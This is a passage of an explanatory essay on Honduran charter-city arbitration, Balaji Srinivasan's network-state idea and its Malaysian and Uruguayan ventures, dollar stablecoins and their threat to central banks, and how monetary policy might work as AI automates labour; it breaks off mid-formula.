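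Investors can reply that a country with a history like Honduras's has no other way to make its promises believable. If each new government can rewrite the constitution or replace the judges, nobody will finance a port that takes twenty years to pay for itself. This is a good argument for protecting money already invested, but a much weaker one for granting a fifty-year right to run courts and police, because fifty years is more than twelve Honduran presidential terms and later voters would have to pay over a billion dollars to reverse the decision.

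Investors do not always win such cases. In October 2026 an ICSID tribunal decided it had no power to hear a separate $460 million claim against Honduras by the Mexican company JLL Capital, as Sarmiento (2026) reported in *Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital*. Governments can also stop offering this kind of arbitration. The United States and Canada ended it between themselves when they replaced their old trade agreement in 2020, with a temporary exception for existing investments. Honduras has instead rejoined ICSID, because it wants foreign investment and has fewer other ways to attract it.

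## Could an online community become a country?

Próspera's founders obtained land and a special law before looking for residents. Balaji Srinivasan, an American investor and former chief technology officer of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, proposes the opposite order. In *The Network State* (2022), he argues that an online community could buy land piece by piece and eventually become a country. Venis (2026), in *No Country for Tech Bros*, calls him "the public face of Silicon Valley secessionism".

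### The seven steps

Srinivasan briefly defines a network state as a "highly aligned online community" that can act together, buys land around the world with its members' money and eventually wins diplomatic recognition. His full definition adds a founder, a shared moral cause, a cryptocurrency, a virtual capital and a public census. He describes seven steps for a community to become a network state.

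1. A founder starts an online community around a cause.
2. Its members learn to act as a group, for instance by bargaining together with a company.
3. They meet in person to build trust, and set up an online economy with its own cryptocurrency.
4. They pool money to buy flats, houses and eventually whole neighbourhoods in different countries.
5. They link these places online into what Srinivasan calls a network archipelago.
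6. They publish a census on a blockchain, a database that many computers keep jointly so that no one can quietly alter it. It is meant to prove how many members there are, what they earn and how much land they own.
7. One existing government recognises the community as a state, and others follow.

Srinivasan illustrates the result with a network state of 1.7 million people who earn $157 billion a year and own 136 square kilometres of land. That is about $92,000 and 80 square metres per member, and the total area is a little smaller than Liechtenstein. He does not think size is an obstacle, since about a fifth of the United Nations' members have fewer than a million people.

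He wants each community to organise around a single moral rule, which he calls its One Commandment. His examples include a society that bans sugar, one that goes offline at set times, and one whose members may take medicines that American regulators have not approved. The first two hardly need a new country, because a landlord can already ban sugar from a building, but the third needs a government to change its law.

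### Do networks now rival states?

Srinivasan thinks that people once feared God above all, then the state, and that the network is the next such power. One of his examples is January 2021, when social media companies cut off Donald Trump while he was still president. Another is encryption. Police can beat a password out of one person, but he argues that "rubber hoses don't scale," meaning that a government can't easily do the same to millions.

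He also concedes that states are still powerful. One part of the book is headed "The State is Still A Leviathan", and he describes governments absorbing networks as well as losing to them. He expects disorder in America but much tighter control in China, and he thinks that control will stop people from leaving. One of the outcomes he considers possible is a "duopoly of digital despotism".

Later events have supported the concessions more than the claim. Trump returned to the presidency after Twitter had banned him, and Twitter, by then renamed X, gave in to a Brazilian judge in 2024. Governments have also found methods that scale better than physical coercion, such as getting tax data from employers and banks.

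### How far have online groups got?

An online community can take the early steps toward becoming a country. In November 2021 more than 17,000 people raised about $47 million online within a week to bid for an early printing of the American constitution, though they lost the auction. That year an online group called CityDAO bought 40 acres in Wyoming. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought about 200 people together in Montenegro for two months.

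The groups were still not independent of governments. CityDAO could buy its land because Wyoming had passed a law that let such groups register as companies, and county planning rules applied to the plot.

The community's census is hard to verify. A blockchain can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true when someone made it. Opening an account costs almost nothing, so one person can pose as a thousand. The community could check passports, but it would then rely on the states that issued them. Its proof of land ownership likewise depends on each country's land registry.

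### What makes a country a country

The usual legal test for statehood comes from the Montevideo Convention, which governments in the Americas signed in 1933. Under it, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

A country can have few people or scattered land. Tuvalu has only about 10,000 people, and Indonesia consists of thousands of islands. But the network state would not govern land just by owning it. Although Qatar's sovereign wealth fund owns Harrods, the London department store, British police enforce the law there. For the network state's plots to count as territory, each host country would have to give up its authority over them.

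The community would also struggle to count as a government. It could freeze a member's coins but not arrest a burglar.

Under the convention, a state exists whether or not others recognise it. In practice, recognition matters a great deal and depends more on politics than on merit. Somaliland has run its own police, army, currency and elections since it broke away from Somalia in 1991, yet no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Taiwan has 23 million people and makes most of the world's advanced chips, but only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with it, because China objects. A network state would have land in many countries, and any of them could object in the same way. To join the UN, it would also need approval from the Security Council, where any of five countries can veto an application.

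The Sovereign Order of Malta is the most encouraging precedent for Srinivasan. This Catholic order lost Malta to Napoleon in 1798 and has no territory apart from a few buildings, but it has diplomatic relations with more than 100 states. It is about nine centuries old, however, and known mainly for medical aid. Governments lose nothing by recognising it, because its members go on paying tax and obeying the law wherever they live.

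### Who polices it, and what happens to members who fall out?

At first the host country's police and army would protect the members, as they protect anyone else. But if the host wanted to take back a network state's apartment building, it would need only a few police officers. Srinivasan's supporters can point out that Iceland has no army and relies on its allies, but Iceland has its own police, and an invader would have to cross the sea.

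Srinivasan's community would rely on a "social smart contract", a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically. Members would sign it when they join and place some of their assets under its control. Siddarth, Weyl and Slaughter, in *We need network societies, not network states*, point out that this would let a ruler seize the assets of anyone judged to have broken the One Commandment. (Weyl is the economist who also criticised *The Sovereign Individual*.) They argue that Srinivasan insists on everyone's right to leave an existing country while making it costly to leave his.

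Suppose a member has deposited $100,000 under the contract and fears losing it if she quarrels with the founder. The founder can then treat her up to $100,000 worse than a rival community would before she would be better off leaving. The deposit raises her cost of leaving, which *The Sovereign Individual* expected technology to reduce.

Srinivasan's answer is that members consent to the terms in advance. He argues that in a democracy 51 per cent can impose their will on the rest, whereas everyone in a network state has chosen its rules. That is a fair description of a network state when it is founded, but members may later change their minds, and their children will not have agreed to the rules.

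Members who cannot pay are a harder problem. Imagine a community of 100 in which ten people each need medical care that costs $60,000 a year. If everyone shares the bill equally, each pays $6,000. If 40 healthy members leave to avoid it, the other 60 must each pay $10,000, which gives more of them a reason to leave. Governments prevent this by making people contribute. A voluntary community can prevent it only by making it hard to leave or by turning away people who are likely to fall ill, who then remain another state's responsibility.

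### The case for network societies

Siddarth and colleagues doubt that many people would join. They reckon that at most 1 per cent of the world's population can afford to buy in and has no strong ties to a religion, family, place or nation. That is a guess, and even if it's right it hardly damages the proposal, because 1 per cent of the world is more than 80 million people and Srinivasan's example needs only 1.7 million.

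Their better argument is that a rule about diet probably could not inspire the sacrifices that founding a state requires. They contrast it with the much deeper convictions behind Liberia, Mormon Utah, Israel and Islamic State. Israel comes closest to Srinivasan's sequence. Theodor Herzl published a book proposing a Jewish state in 1896, and from 1901 a fund collected donations from Jews in many countries to buy land. But by 1948 Jews owned only about 7 per cent of the land in Palestine, and the state came out of British rule, a UN vote and a war.

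Instead of network states, Siddarth and colleagues want "network societies", in which people belong to many overlapping communities at once and none of these claims to be sovereign. A group of patients, a river basin and a profession might each manage its own affairs across borders, and put pressure on governments where it needs their help. They suggest new ways to pay for shared projects, such as matching people's donations according to how many support a project and how diverse they are. One formula for this sets a project's total funding at

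(√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²,

where each c is one person's donation. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets only $100.

This favours projects with broad support, but like Srinivasan's census it is vulnerable to fake accounts, and one donor with 100 of them can collect the $10,000. Someone also has to supply the other $9,900. Network societies are easier to start than network states, since they need no land or recognition. For the same reason, they cannot replace the territorial state, which would still collect taxes and run the police.

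### How would anyone get from here to there?

The economist Arnold Kling has asked this question about Srinivasan's proposal, and it is hardest to answer for the last step. The members in Srinivasan's example earn $157 billion a year. If their home countries collect a quarter of that in tax, letting them go would cost those countries about $39 billion a year. The network state could compensate them, but then its members would save little or nothing in tax.

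A country where the members don't yet live has much less to lose, so Srinivasan would start with one small government. He points out that small states already do business with technology companies, as when Tuvalu licensed its ".tv" web addresses, and that El Salvador made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. But Tuvalu gave up no authority over its territory, and El Salvador stopped requiring businesses to accept bitcoin in 2025, after the International Monetary Fund made this change a condition of a loan. If a government grants a community special status on its land, the result is something like a charter city, which a later government can take away.

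Srinivasan also warns against relying too much on the failure rate of earlier attempts, since most start-ups fail too, but a few change the world. UN membership has grown from 51 countries in 1945 to 193. But most of the new members were former colonies or parts of a country that broke up, and their people already lived in the territory.

Supporters can also argue that the early steps are worthwhile in themselves, since a community that never becomes a country may still give its members friends, cheaper housing and a better chance of a visa. Buterin liked this side of the book when he reviewed it in 2022, but he worried that network states might serve only the wealthy and that Srinivasan gave founders too much power. This modest version of the proposal is quite plausible, but it doesn't threaten the territorial state.

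### What exists in late 2026

| | Network School, Malaysia | Praxis, Uruguay |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Closed in July 2026 | Agreement signed, city not built |
| Sign-ups | Paying guests, not citizens | An unclear number of online "Praxians" |
| Residents | About 200 before it closed | None in a Praxis city |
| Money planned | $122 million expansion, put on hold | $1 billion, a projection |
| Money received | Fees of roughly $3.6 million a year | About $19 million from venture investors by 2022 |
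| Whose law applies | Malaysia's | Uruguay's |

#### Network School

Srinivasan opened Network School in 2024 in a hotel in Forest City, a largely empty Chinese development in southern Malaysia. By his own count the first group had 128 people, and the school later had several hundred guests at a time, according to CTech's *Balaji Srinivasan wanted a network state. He found the limits of sovereignty* (2026). *Network School* (Mustaffa, 2026) put the number at about 200 in July 2026. Guests paid $1,500 a month for a room, meals, a gym and workshops, while a flat nearby could cost as little as $270. Participants spoke to Mustaffa only anonymously, because they apparently risked expulsion for talking to the media. Unlike a business choosing its customers, a democratic government could not expel a citizen for giving an interview.

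That month, activists alleged that Israelis were staying at the school. Malaysia does not admit people on Israeli passports without special permission. Immigration officers checked 266 people from 40 countries and found their documents in order. Srinivasan called the allegations a "fake story by anonymous internet trolls" and said he would withdraw his capital unless the prime minister gave him assurances, according to Malaysiakini's *'Give us assurances or lose our capital'* (2026). He also suspended the planned expansion, CNA's *Forest City’s Network School says US$122m investment plan on hold* (2026) reported.

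The threat failed, and on 21 July the city council revoked the school's licence and ordered it to stop all activity from the next day. AsiaOne's *Malaysia revokes licence of Network School in Forest City* (2026) quotes the state's chief minister as saying that no investor could stand "above the sovereignty of the country's laws". The legal grounds were more ordinary. Devi's *Malaysia’s Network School premises closed, signboards taken down and covered* (2026) reports that officials found the operator had broken its licence conditions and the rules on how it could use the building. The Straits Times' *Network School premises in Johor’s Forest City closed* (2026) reports that a closure notice was on the door by the morning after the council's order.

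Srinivasan had little leverage over Malaysia. He had only planned to spend the $122 million, and even if he had spent it all in one year, it would have been about 0.03 per cent of the country's output. His book also weakened his position, because some Malaysians cited its aim of creating new countries as a danger to their sovereignty, and announcing the seventh step makes it harder to find a host country for the fourth.

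On 22 July, the day the closure took effect, Astana TV's *Қазақстанда Network School алғашқы кампусын ашу жоспарлануда* (2026) reported that Network School had signed a memorandum with Kazakhstan's AI ministry. The school officially opened in Astana in early September, according to Astana TV's *Network School Астанада ресми түрде іске қосылды* (2026). A "Network City" may also be built in the resort area of Burabay, according to Ақ Жайық's *В Бурабае могут создать международный технологический городок Network City*. In November, President Tokayev gave Srinivasan a state decoration, according to Брынюк's *Президент наградил орденом основателя Network School Баладжи Шринивасана* (2026).

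Supporters can fairly say that exit worked, since the school lost its host country and found another within weeks. But it needed government approval in both countries, and Kazakhstan's government can withdraw that approval, as Malaysia's did.

#### Praxis

Praxis is a New York company and online community that describes itself as a digital nation. Its founders spent years looking for land. They thought the Mediterranean was too close to active conflicts, and the public rejected their idea of buying Greenland, according to Diario de Yucatán's *Quieren construir en Uruguay una ciudad del futuro* (2026). In September 2026, Praxis signed an agreement to build inside +Colonia, a property development in Colonia del Sacramento, across the river from Buenos Aires (Bubola, *Las empresas tecnológicas del mundo miran a la ciudad del futuro*, 2026).

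Praxis does not have most of the money it has announced. In 2024 it announced $525 million of financing, which it could draw in stages as the project advanced. Pérez (2026) reports in *Nación” de personas con “estándares de belleza europeo-occidentales* that the $1 billion announced for Uruguay is a projection, and that nobody has committed to invest it. She also reports that Peter Thiel declined to invest directly because he doubted that Praxis could carry out the project.

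So far, Praxis is acting like a developer's business partner rather than a rival government. Its chief executive has met Uruguay's president, Yamandú Orsi (Caras y Caretas, *Orsi se reunió con el CEO de Praxis*). The developer has had to submit the next stage of +Colonia to the environment ministry (Mendez, 2026, *¿“Ciudad eterna” o “extractivismo”?*). Uruguayan experts still worry about sovereignty and special privileges, and want to know more about how the city would work (Barrios, 2026, *Proyecto Praxis abre interrogantes sobre soberanía, privilegios y desarrollo tecnológico en Uruguay*). Praxis would need Uruguay's government to grant any exemption from tax or regulation, even on land it bought or leased.

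## Could private digital money displace central banks?

Almost anyone can issue a currency without the government consent that a new city or country needs, but getting other people to use it is difficult. Davidson and Rees-Mogg nevertheless expected private digital money to replace national currencies, an idea economists had already been arguing about for two decades.

### Hayek's competing currencies

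In 1976 the economist Friedrich Hayek proposed abolishing the state's monopoly on issuing money. Inflation was high in most rich countries, and he thought governments had nearly always used the monopoly "to defraud and plunder the people". *Hayek* (Issing 1999), a lecture Issing gave while on the board of the European Central Bank, explains how the plan would work. Banks would issue money under their own brands, with exchange rates that moved freely. If one bank issued too much, prices in its currency would rise and customers would switch to a rival, so only banks whose money kept its value would survive.

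Hayek reopened the question of whether governments should provide money, which most economists had thought settled. According to Econlib's *Competing Money Supplies*, even Milton Friedman, who had accepted several reasons for governments to do so, reconsidered them with Anna Schwartz in 1986.

Issing doubts that the plan would produce stable prices even if it worked. Competition would force issuers to give holders about the same return as they could get elsewhere, where

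return = interest + gain in purchasing power.

Banknotes pay no interest. If savers can earn 3 per cent a year after inflation elsewhere, banknotes match that return only if prices fall by about 3 per cent a year.

His more important objection is that the currency people set prices in is a convention, like a language. A shop in Leeds sets its prices in pounds because its customers earn pounds, and they accept wages in pounds because shops take pounds. The first person to switch to a slightly better currency gains almost nothing, so a badly run currency can keep its users for a long time. Taxes strengthen the national currency's position, because a shop that sold everything in a private currency would still owe VAT in pounds and would lose money if the pound rose before the bill was due.

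This protection has limits, because people do change currencies when prices rise fast enough. Many Ecuadorians had switched to the dollar before their government adopted it. But they chose a currency that another state issued and hundreds of millions of people already used.

### Why hardly anyone earns a wage in bitcoin

Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, has been the largest test of money without a state. It lacks the issuer that Hayek's plan relied on to keep the money's value steady by creating or withdrawing it. The software releases new coins on a fixed schedule up to a limit of 21 million, so any change in demand changes the price.

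Bitcoin reached about $126,000 in October 2025 and was worth about $60,000 in late November 2026. A monthly salary fixed in bitcoin at the peak, when it was worth $3,000, would have fallen to about $1,400. If bitcoin had doubled instead, the same salary would have cost the employer $6,000. Businesses that accept bitcoin therefore usually set their prices in dollars and calculate the bitcoin amount at the moment of sale.

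Making bitcoin legal tender did not bring it into wide use in El Salvador. From September 2021, the government gave $30 in bitcoin to anyone who downloaded its payment app. Fernando Alvarez, David Argente and Diana Van Patten surveyed 1,800 households a few months later. More than 60 per cent of people who had downloaded the app stopped using it after spending the bonus, and only about a fifth of businesses accepted bitcoin. However, El Salvador already used the US dollar, so its people had less reason to want an alternative than people whose currency was collapsing.

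### How a dollar stablecoin works

A stablecoin is a privately issued digital token meant to keep a fixed value against a currency, usually the dollar. Pegging it to a state's currency removes bitcoin's main defect as money, its unstable value.

1. A trading firm sends $1 million to Circle, the American company that issues the stablecoin USDC. Circle creates a million tokens on a blockchain and sends them to the firm.
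2. Circle keeps the money as reserves, mostly short-term US government debt and overnight loans secured on such debt. At an interest rate of 4 per cent it earns $40,000 a year, and it pays token holders no interest directly.
3. The firm sells the tokens to other people, who can send them to anyone with a digital wallet at any hour.
4. A registered customer returns tokens to Circle, which destroys them and pays a dollar for each.

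Most stablecoin holders cannot redeem their tokens directly with the issuer for dollars. *Understanding Stablecoins* (Adrian, Bains and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, explains that the two largest issuers require registration and charge a fee, and that Tether, the biggest, redeems no less than $100,000 at a time. Everyone else has to sell on an exchange. Registered traders keep the exchange price close to a dollar, because if it drops to 99 cents, they can buy a million tokens for $990,000 and redeem them for $1 million.

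When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of Circle's reserves for USDC, about 8 per cent of the total. Even if Circle had lost all of that money, each token would still have had about 92 cents behind it. The price fell to 88 cents because holders rushed to sell over a weekend when they could not redeem their tokens. It recovered after the American government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

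In a bigger run, issuers would have to sell large amounts of government debt at once. Adrian and colleagues cite an early estimate that the interest rate on short-term US debt falls by 0.02 percentage points when $3.5 billion flows into stablecoins and rises by 0.06 to 0.08 points when the same amount flows out.

In a milder test, the supply of dollar stablecoins shrank by $14.8 billion between 31 October and 26 November 2026, the largest monthly fall since May 2022, according to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026). The two largest tokens still traded within a tenth of a cent of $1.

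That left $282.2 billion of dollar stablecoins, less than a sixtieth of the deposits in American banks. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC made up about 85 per cent of the market in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). Of all stablecoins backed by ordinary currencies, 99.4 per cent by value are tied to the dollar, according to *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report. Hayek wanted issuers to compete by offering money that held its value better than the government's, but Circle and Tether compete to distribute the government's money, and their tokens lose value to American inflation as fast as a dollar bill does.

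### Singleness, elasticity and integrity

The BIS judges new forms of money by three tests. Central banks own the BIS, so it has an interest in the answer, but the tests are reasonable.

Singleness means that every form of a currency exchanges one for one. In Britain, £50 at any bank buys as much as a £50 note. In the United States before the Civil War, private banks printed their own notes, which traded at a small discount far from the issuing bank. When confidence fell, the discounts widened and merchants refused notes they did not recognise. Stablecoins also tend to trade slightly above or below a dollar, and exchanging USDC on one blockchain for USDC on another requires an intermediary. The BIS accepts that bank deposits above the insured limit can fail this test too.

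Elasticity means the supply of money can expand when people need to make payments. On the day taxes are due, a bank's customers may send the government £2 billion in a morning. The bank can borrow reserves from the central bank for a few hours so that every payment goes through. By contrast, a stablecoin issuer has to receive a dollar before it can create a token, and no central bank has promised to lend to it in a panic.

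Integrity means keeping criminals out. A bank checks who its customers are, reports suspicious payments and can stop them. A fraudster who keeps tokens in his own digital wallet can receive $5 million without any company checking his identity. Issuers can freeze the tokens at a particular address, and often have, but someone has to notice the crime first.

On elasticity, defenders of stablecoins reasonably argue that an issuer unable to create money by lending cannot lose its customers' money on bad loans either, and that banks can go on lending. On integrity, they point out that a public blockchain keeps a permanent record of every payment, while cash leaves none. That is true, but large sums of cash are harder to move across borders, since $5 million in hundred-dollar bills weighs about 50 kilograms and has to get past customs. The lack of singleness is a real weakness for everyday payments,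 but someone whose own currency loses a third of its value every year will hardly care that a one-dollar token is worth 99.9 cents.

### The BIS's scenarios

The BIS traces what happens when households in a closed economy move $100 from their bank accounts into stablecoins. The result depends on what the issuer does with the money. In the second case below, the BIS assumes that the issuer buys $25 of government debt from banks and $75 from investment funds and similar sellers, which put the money back in banks.

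| The issuer holds | Total bank deposits | Effect on banks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | No change | One large deposit, which can leave at once, replaces many small ones |
| Short-term government debt | −$25 | Banks also own $25 less of safe government debt |
| Central bank reserves | −$100 | Banks lose $100 of their own reserves |

In all three cases banks have to compete harder for money, which makes loans more expensive. When issuers buy government debt, the government also borrows more cheaply and can cut taxes or spend more. The BIS modelled both effects on the American economy with stablecoins worth $1 trillion, $2 trillion and $3 trillion. More expensive loans slightly outweighed cheaper government borrowing, so output fell, but only a little even at $3 trillion, ten times the market's size today. The effect on output could become positive if foreigners held half the stablecoins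 or if the government had much more debt. The model also leaves out any convenience people get from using stablecoins.

### How a weak currency loses its users

The danger is greater in a country with high inflation. Suppose a dentist there sells a million pesos from her bank account to buy dollar tokens. If the central bank is selling dollars to hold up the exchange rate, it buys the pesos, and the dentist's bank loses both the deposit and the reserves behind it. Otherwise another resident buys them, but only at a lower dollar price. The peso falls and imports cost more, which gives the dentist's neighbours a reason to buy tokens too. Either way, peso savings shrink relative to the economy, and local banks have less to lend.

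The central bank has less influence over borrowers when they switch from pesos to dollars. If peso loans equal 50 per cent of national output, raising interest rates by one percentage point costs borrowers about 0.5 per cent of output a year. If three-fifths of that borrowing switches to dollars, the same rise costs them only 0.2 per cent. Interest rates on the dollar loans follow those of the US Federal Reserve, which may be cutting rates while the country needs to raise them.

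The state also loses seigniorage, its income from issuing money. A central bank pays nothing on the cash people hold but earns interest on the assets it bought with that cash. If cash equals 5 per cent of output and the interest rate is 20 per cent, the central bank earns 1 per cent of output a year. If residents swap half their cash for dollar tokens, the state loses 0.5 per cent of output. For a government that collects 10 per cent of output in tax, that is a twentieth of its revenue. The token issuer, earning 4 per cent on the dollars, gets about 0.1 per cent of output. Most of the difference stays with residents, who no longer lose it to inflation. This is a strong argument for letting them buy the tokens.

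Residents have long done the same thing with dollar bills and dollar bank accounts. But a stablecoin needs only a phone, so a government cannot stop people from using one simply by forbidding banks to open dollar accounts.

### How far it has gone

Adrian and colleagues estimate that between 2020 and 2024 stablecoin holdings rose from almost nothing to the equivalent of 1.5 per cent of bank deposits in Africa and the Middle East, and 2.7 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean. These are shares of all deposits according to the paper's text, but of foreign-currency deposits according to the note to its chart. If the note is right, the holdings equal only about 0.3 and 0.7 per cent of all deposits. Either way, dollarisation through stablecoins is still far smaller than through ordinary foreign-currency accounts, which make up 20 and 25 per cent of deposits in the two regions.

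People use stablecoins mostly to trade other cryptocurrencies. The BIS reports $28 trillion of stablecoin transactions in 2025, but a stricter count based on Visa data comes to about $390 billion a year. Adrian and colleagues estimate that cross-border stablecoin payments totalled about $1.5 trillion in 2024, roughly 0.15 per cent of all cross-border payments.

Even so, the flows are large enough to affect exchange rates. The BIS cites evidence that when money moves from a local currency into dollar stablecoins, the currency weakens on the ordinary foreign-exchange market. It also found that stablecoin inflows were about the same in countries that restrict their use across borders as in countries that don't. This could mean that the restrictions don't work, or that governments imposed them where demand was strongest, which would hide any effect.

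Central banks have faced competition from other currencies before. The BIS notes that a high share of foreign-currency deposits tends to last for years after a crisis but has not generally stopped central banks from controlling inflation. Peru brought inflation down to about 2 per cent in the early 2000s while most of its bank deposits were still in dollars, and many savers later returned to the local currency.

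### Why the United States gains

When someone outside the United States buys dollar tokens, the issuer invests the money in American government debt. Savings that had been captive to the buyer's own government now help fund the American one. Issuers held about 2 per cent of the US Treasury's short-term debt in late 2025, according to Adrian and colleagues.

Congress encouraged dollar stablecoins in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which takes effect by 18 January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, insured bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets for every token. They may not pay holders interest. If an issuer goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserves. Federal regulators supervise the largest issuers, while smaller ones can choose a state regulator with comparable rules.

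Tokens held abroad also create a risk for the United States. A panic among holders in Lagos or Istanbul could force issuers to sell US government debt quickly, and the Federal Reserve might have to intervene with newly created dollars.

### Will AI agents choose their own money?

Some people in the industry expect AI agents to bring stablecoins into everyday use. Suppose an agent researching a report wants to buy one article for two cents. American businesses typically pay about 30 cents plus 3 per cent on each card sale, so the seller would lose money. A stablecoin payment on a cheap blockchain can cost a fraction of a cent. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402, a standard way for software to make such payments. The agent requests a page, the website replies with a price, and the agent sends tokens to receive the page.

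So far the measured amounts are tiny. The x402 website reported about 75 million payments, worth about $24 million in total, in a 30-day period around the end of 2025. At that rate, they would be less than 0.1 per cent of even Visa's stricter count of stablecoin payments. Some of the early activity was speculation, including a rush in October 2025 to create a joke token called PING. Adrian and colleagues report that bots and other automated systems make about 80 per cent of stablecoin transactions, but these are mostly trading programs that exploit small price differences and need no advanced AI.

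The consultancy McKinsey expects AI agents to handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer purchases worldwide by 2030. That forecast covers shopping by any payment method, so it is weak evidence about stablecoins. When OpenAI let people buy things inside ChatGPT in September 2025, buyers paid with ordinary cards. Very small payments don't need stablecoins either, since a website can take a $20 deposit from an agent's owner and deduct two cents at a time, much as AI companies already bill for their models.

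Agents could matter more if they can convert any currency at the moment of payment for almost nothing. A saver would then no longer need to hold the currency that shops use. The dentist could keep all her savings in dollars while her agent buys just enough pesos for each purchase. This would weaken the network effect that Issing thought would protect an established currency, at least for saving and paying. It would have little effect on which currency people use for wages, rents and debts, which they fix in advance. If her patients pay in pesos and she owes her rent in dollars, free conversion does not help her when the peso falls.

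### Digital cash, digital deposits and bans

The BIS wants banks to adopt the technology themselves. A tokenised deposit is an ordinary bank deposit recorded on a shared digital ledger, so it can move at any hour as part of an automatic transaction. Banks still settle with one another in central bank money. Eight central banks and more than 40 financial institutions have built a prototype called Project Agorá, in which a payment between currencies goes through either completely or not at all. Businesses would benefit most, while the dentist would still have the peso deposit she wanted to get rid of.

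Central banks can also issue digital cash directly to the public, known as a central bank digital currency (CBDC). A 2024 survey found that 85 of 93 central banks were studying a CBDC for the public, for banks or for both. Adrian and colleagues count only three countries that have launched one for the public, the Bahamas, Jamaica and Nigeria. An IMF economist found that 98.5 per cent of Nigeria's CBDC wallets went unused in a typical week. The European Central Bank is preparing a digital euro for 2029, if EU lawmakers approve it, and has considered a limit of around €3,000 per person to keep people from emptying their bank accounts into it. In January 2025, President Trump forbade federal agencies to work on an American CBDC. Opponents fear that a government could use a CBDC to watch or block every purchase. Privacy rules can reduce this risk, but a later government could change them.

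Bans work poorly where people badly want dollars. Between 2021 and 2023, Nigeria barred its banks from serving cryptocurrency exchanges, and many customers traded directly with one another instead. A ban can still keep stablecoins out of shops and company accounts, because a government can punish a business much more easily than an individual trading by phone.

The European Union chose to license issuers, and exchanges there stopped offering Tether's USDT because Tether had not sought a licence. The law led Europeans to switch to another company's dollar token, USDC, rather than to tokens in euros. EconoTimes' *Stablecoins Exceed $305 Billion* (2026) reports that USDC now accounts for more than 95 per cent of the observable value of regulated tokens in the EU, and tokens in euros for about 1 per cent.

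Issuers object most to the ban on paying interest, which American and European law both impose. They say it protects banks from competition, and they have a point, since it lets banks keep paying little for deposits. Some holders can still earn a return despite the ban, because Circle shares its income with Coinbase, which can reward customers for holding USDC.

### Which central banks are exposed, and to whom

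*The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (Aldasoro, Frost and Ito, 2026) describes three possible futures. Stablecoins could stay a niche product for cryptocurrency traders, replace weak currencies with digital dollars, or become part of local payment systems as tokens in the local currency. Different countries may well end up with different outcomes.

Central banks are most exposed where inflation is high, investors distrust the government, and people already save and set prices in dollars. Nigeria, Turkey and Argentina have all had at least some of these conditions in recent years. Countries such as Ecuador already use the US dollar, so they have no currency of their own to displace. An exposed central bank's best defence is to bring inflation down, and a fast, cheap local payment system also helps. Brazil's central bank has run one called Pix since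 2020, and most adults there use it.

The euro area, Britain and Japan are in much less danger, because people there have little reason to abandon their currencies. All three could still come to depend on American companies for payments, which would matter in a dispute with the US government.

For most central banks, the rival is the Federal Reserve, with private companies distributing digital versions of its currency. Someone who swaps naira for USDC, a token Circle issues and pegs to the dollar, escapes Nigerian inflation. But the Federal Reserve then sets the interest rate that matters to her savings, and an American court can order Circle to freeze them.

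## What could a central bank do in an economy with little human labour?

A central bank has little influence once its public has moved to another currency. If people keep the national currency while machines do most of the work, the central bank can still set the interest rate on the reserves it creates, because that power doesn't depend on anyone having a job. Whether the rate would still affect prices is less certain. Economists have modelled machines taking over a little more of the work, but claims about an economy with almost no wages are extrapolation.

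### How an interest rate reaches prices

Suppose the central bank raises its rate from 3 to 4 per cent. Mortgages and business loans cost more, so families put off buying houses and companies put off building. Share prices tend to fall, and shareholders spend less. Foreign investors buy the currency for its higher return, which makes imports cheaper. Firms with fewer orders hire fewer people, workers settle for smaller pay rises, and costs grow more slowly. Much of the effect on inflation takes a year or more to appear.

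Some of these links are already weak. Mortgage rates depend largely on investors' long-term expectations. When US Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh signalled in August 2026 that he might raise rates, long-term rates barely moved, according to PBS's *Warsh raises stakes for Fed's next meeting*.

Of the ways a central bank influences prices, the one that works through wages would weaken most. Slowing pay growth by one percentage point slows the growth of firms' costs by 0.6 points if wages make up 60 per cent of those costs, but by only 0.1 points if they make up 10 per cent.

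Borrowing for AI may also respond less to interest rates than borrowing for houses. The yearly cost of using an asset is roughly the interest on its price plus the value it loses. If a house loses 2 per cent of its value a year, a rise in interest rates from 5 to 6 per cent increases its yearly cost from 7 to 8 per cent of its price, or by a seventh. A chip that lasts five years loses 20 per cent a year, so the same rise increases its yearly cost from 25 to 26 per cent, or by a twenty-fifth. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) describes a similar split in the United States, where high rates have held back housing while spending on data centres has surged.

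Low interest rates could also become a poor way to create jobs. In the model in Fornaro and Wolf's *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), cheap credit can lead firms to buy machines, which raises output but does little for employment or inflation.

Researchers disagree about what automation does to the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and how busy the economy is. *Robot Adoption and Inflation Dynamics* (Basso and Rachedi, 2025) compares American metropolitan areas and finds that inflation responded less to unemployment where firms had adopted more robots. The effect was larger in heavily unionised areas, which supports the paper's explanation that workers who fear replacement don't push for higher pay even when jobs are plentiful. On this evidence, the more firms automate, the more unemployment a central bank would have to cause to lower inflation by a given amount.

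Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, get the opposite result from a theoretical model. In it, wages change slowly, but the price of using machines can jump when demand exceeds what they can produce, so the more of the work machines do, the faster prices rise when the economy overheats.

In an economy with little human labour, a central bank might learn less about inflation from unemployment and more from shortages of chips and electricity. *The Economics of AI Inference* (2026) proposes adding the price of computing to the formulas that guide interest rates. The idea is sensible, but the paper's estimates come from 2022 to 2026, when AI was a tiny part of most firms' costs.

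### The neutral rate and fast growth

A central bank also needs to know what counts as a high or low rate. The neutral real interest rate is the rate, after inflation, that keeps the economy at full capacity without pushing inflation up or down. A standard formula for it is

r = ρ + γg,

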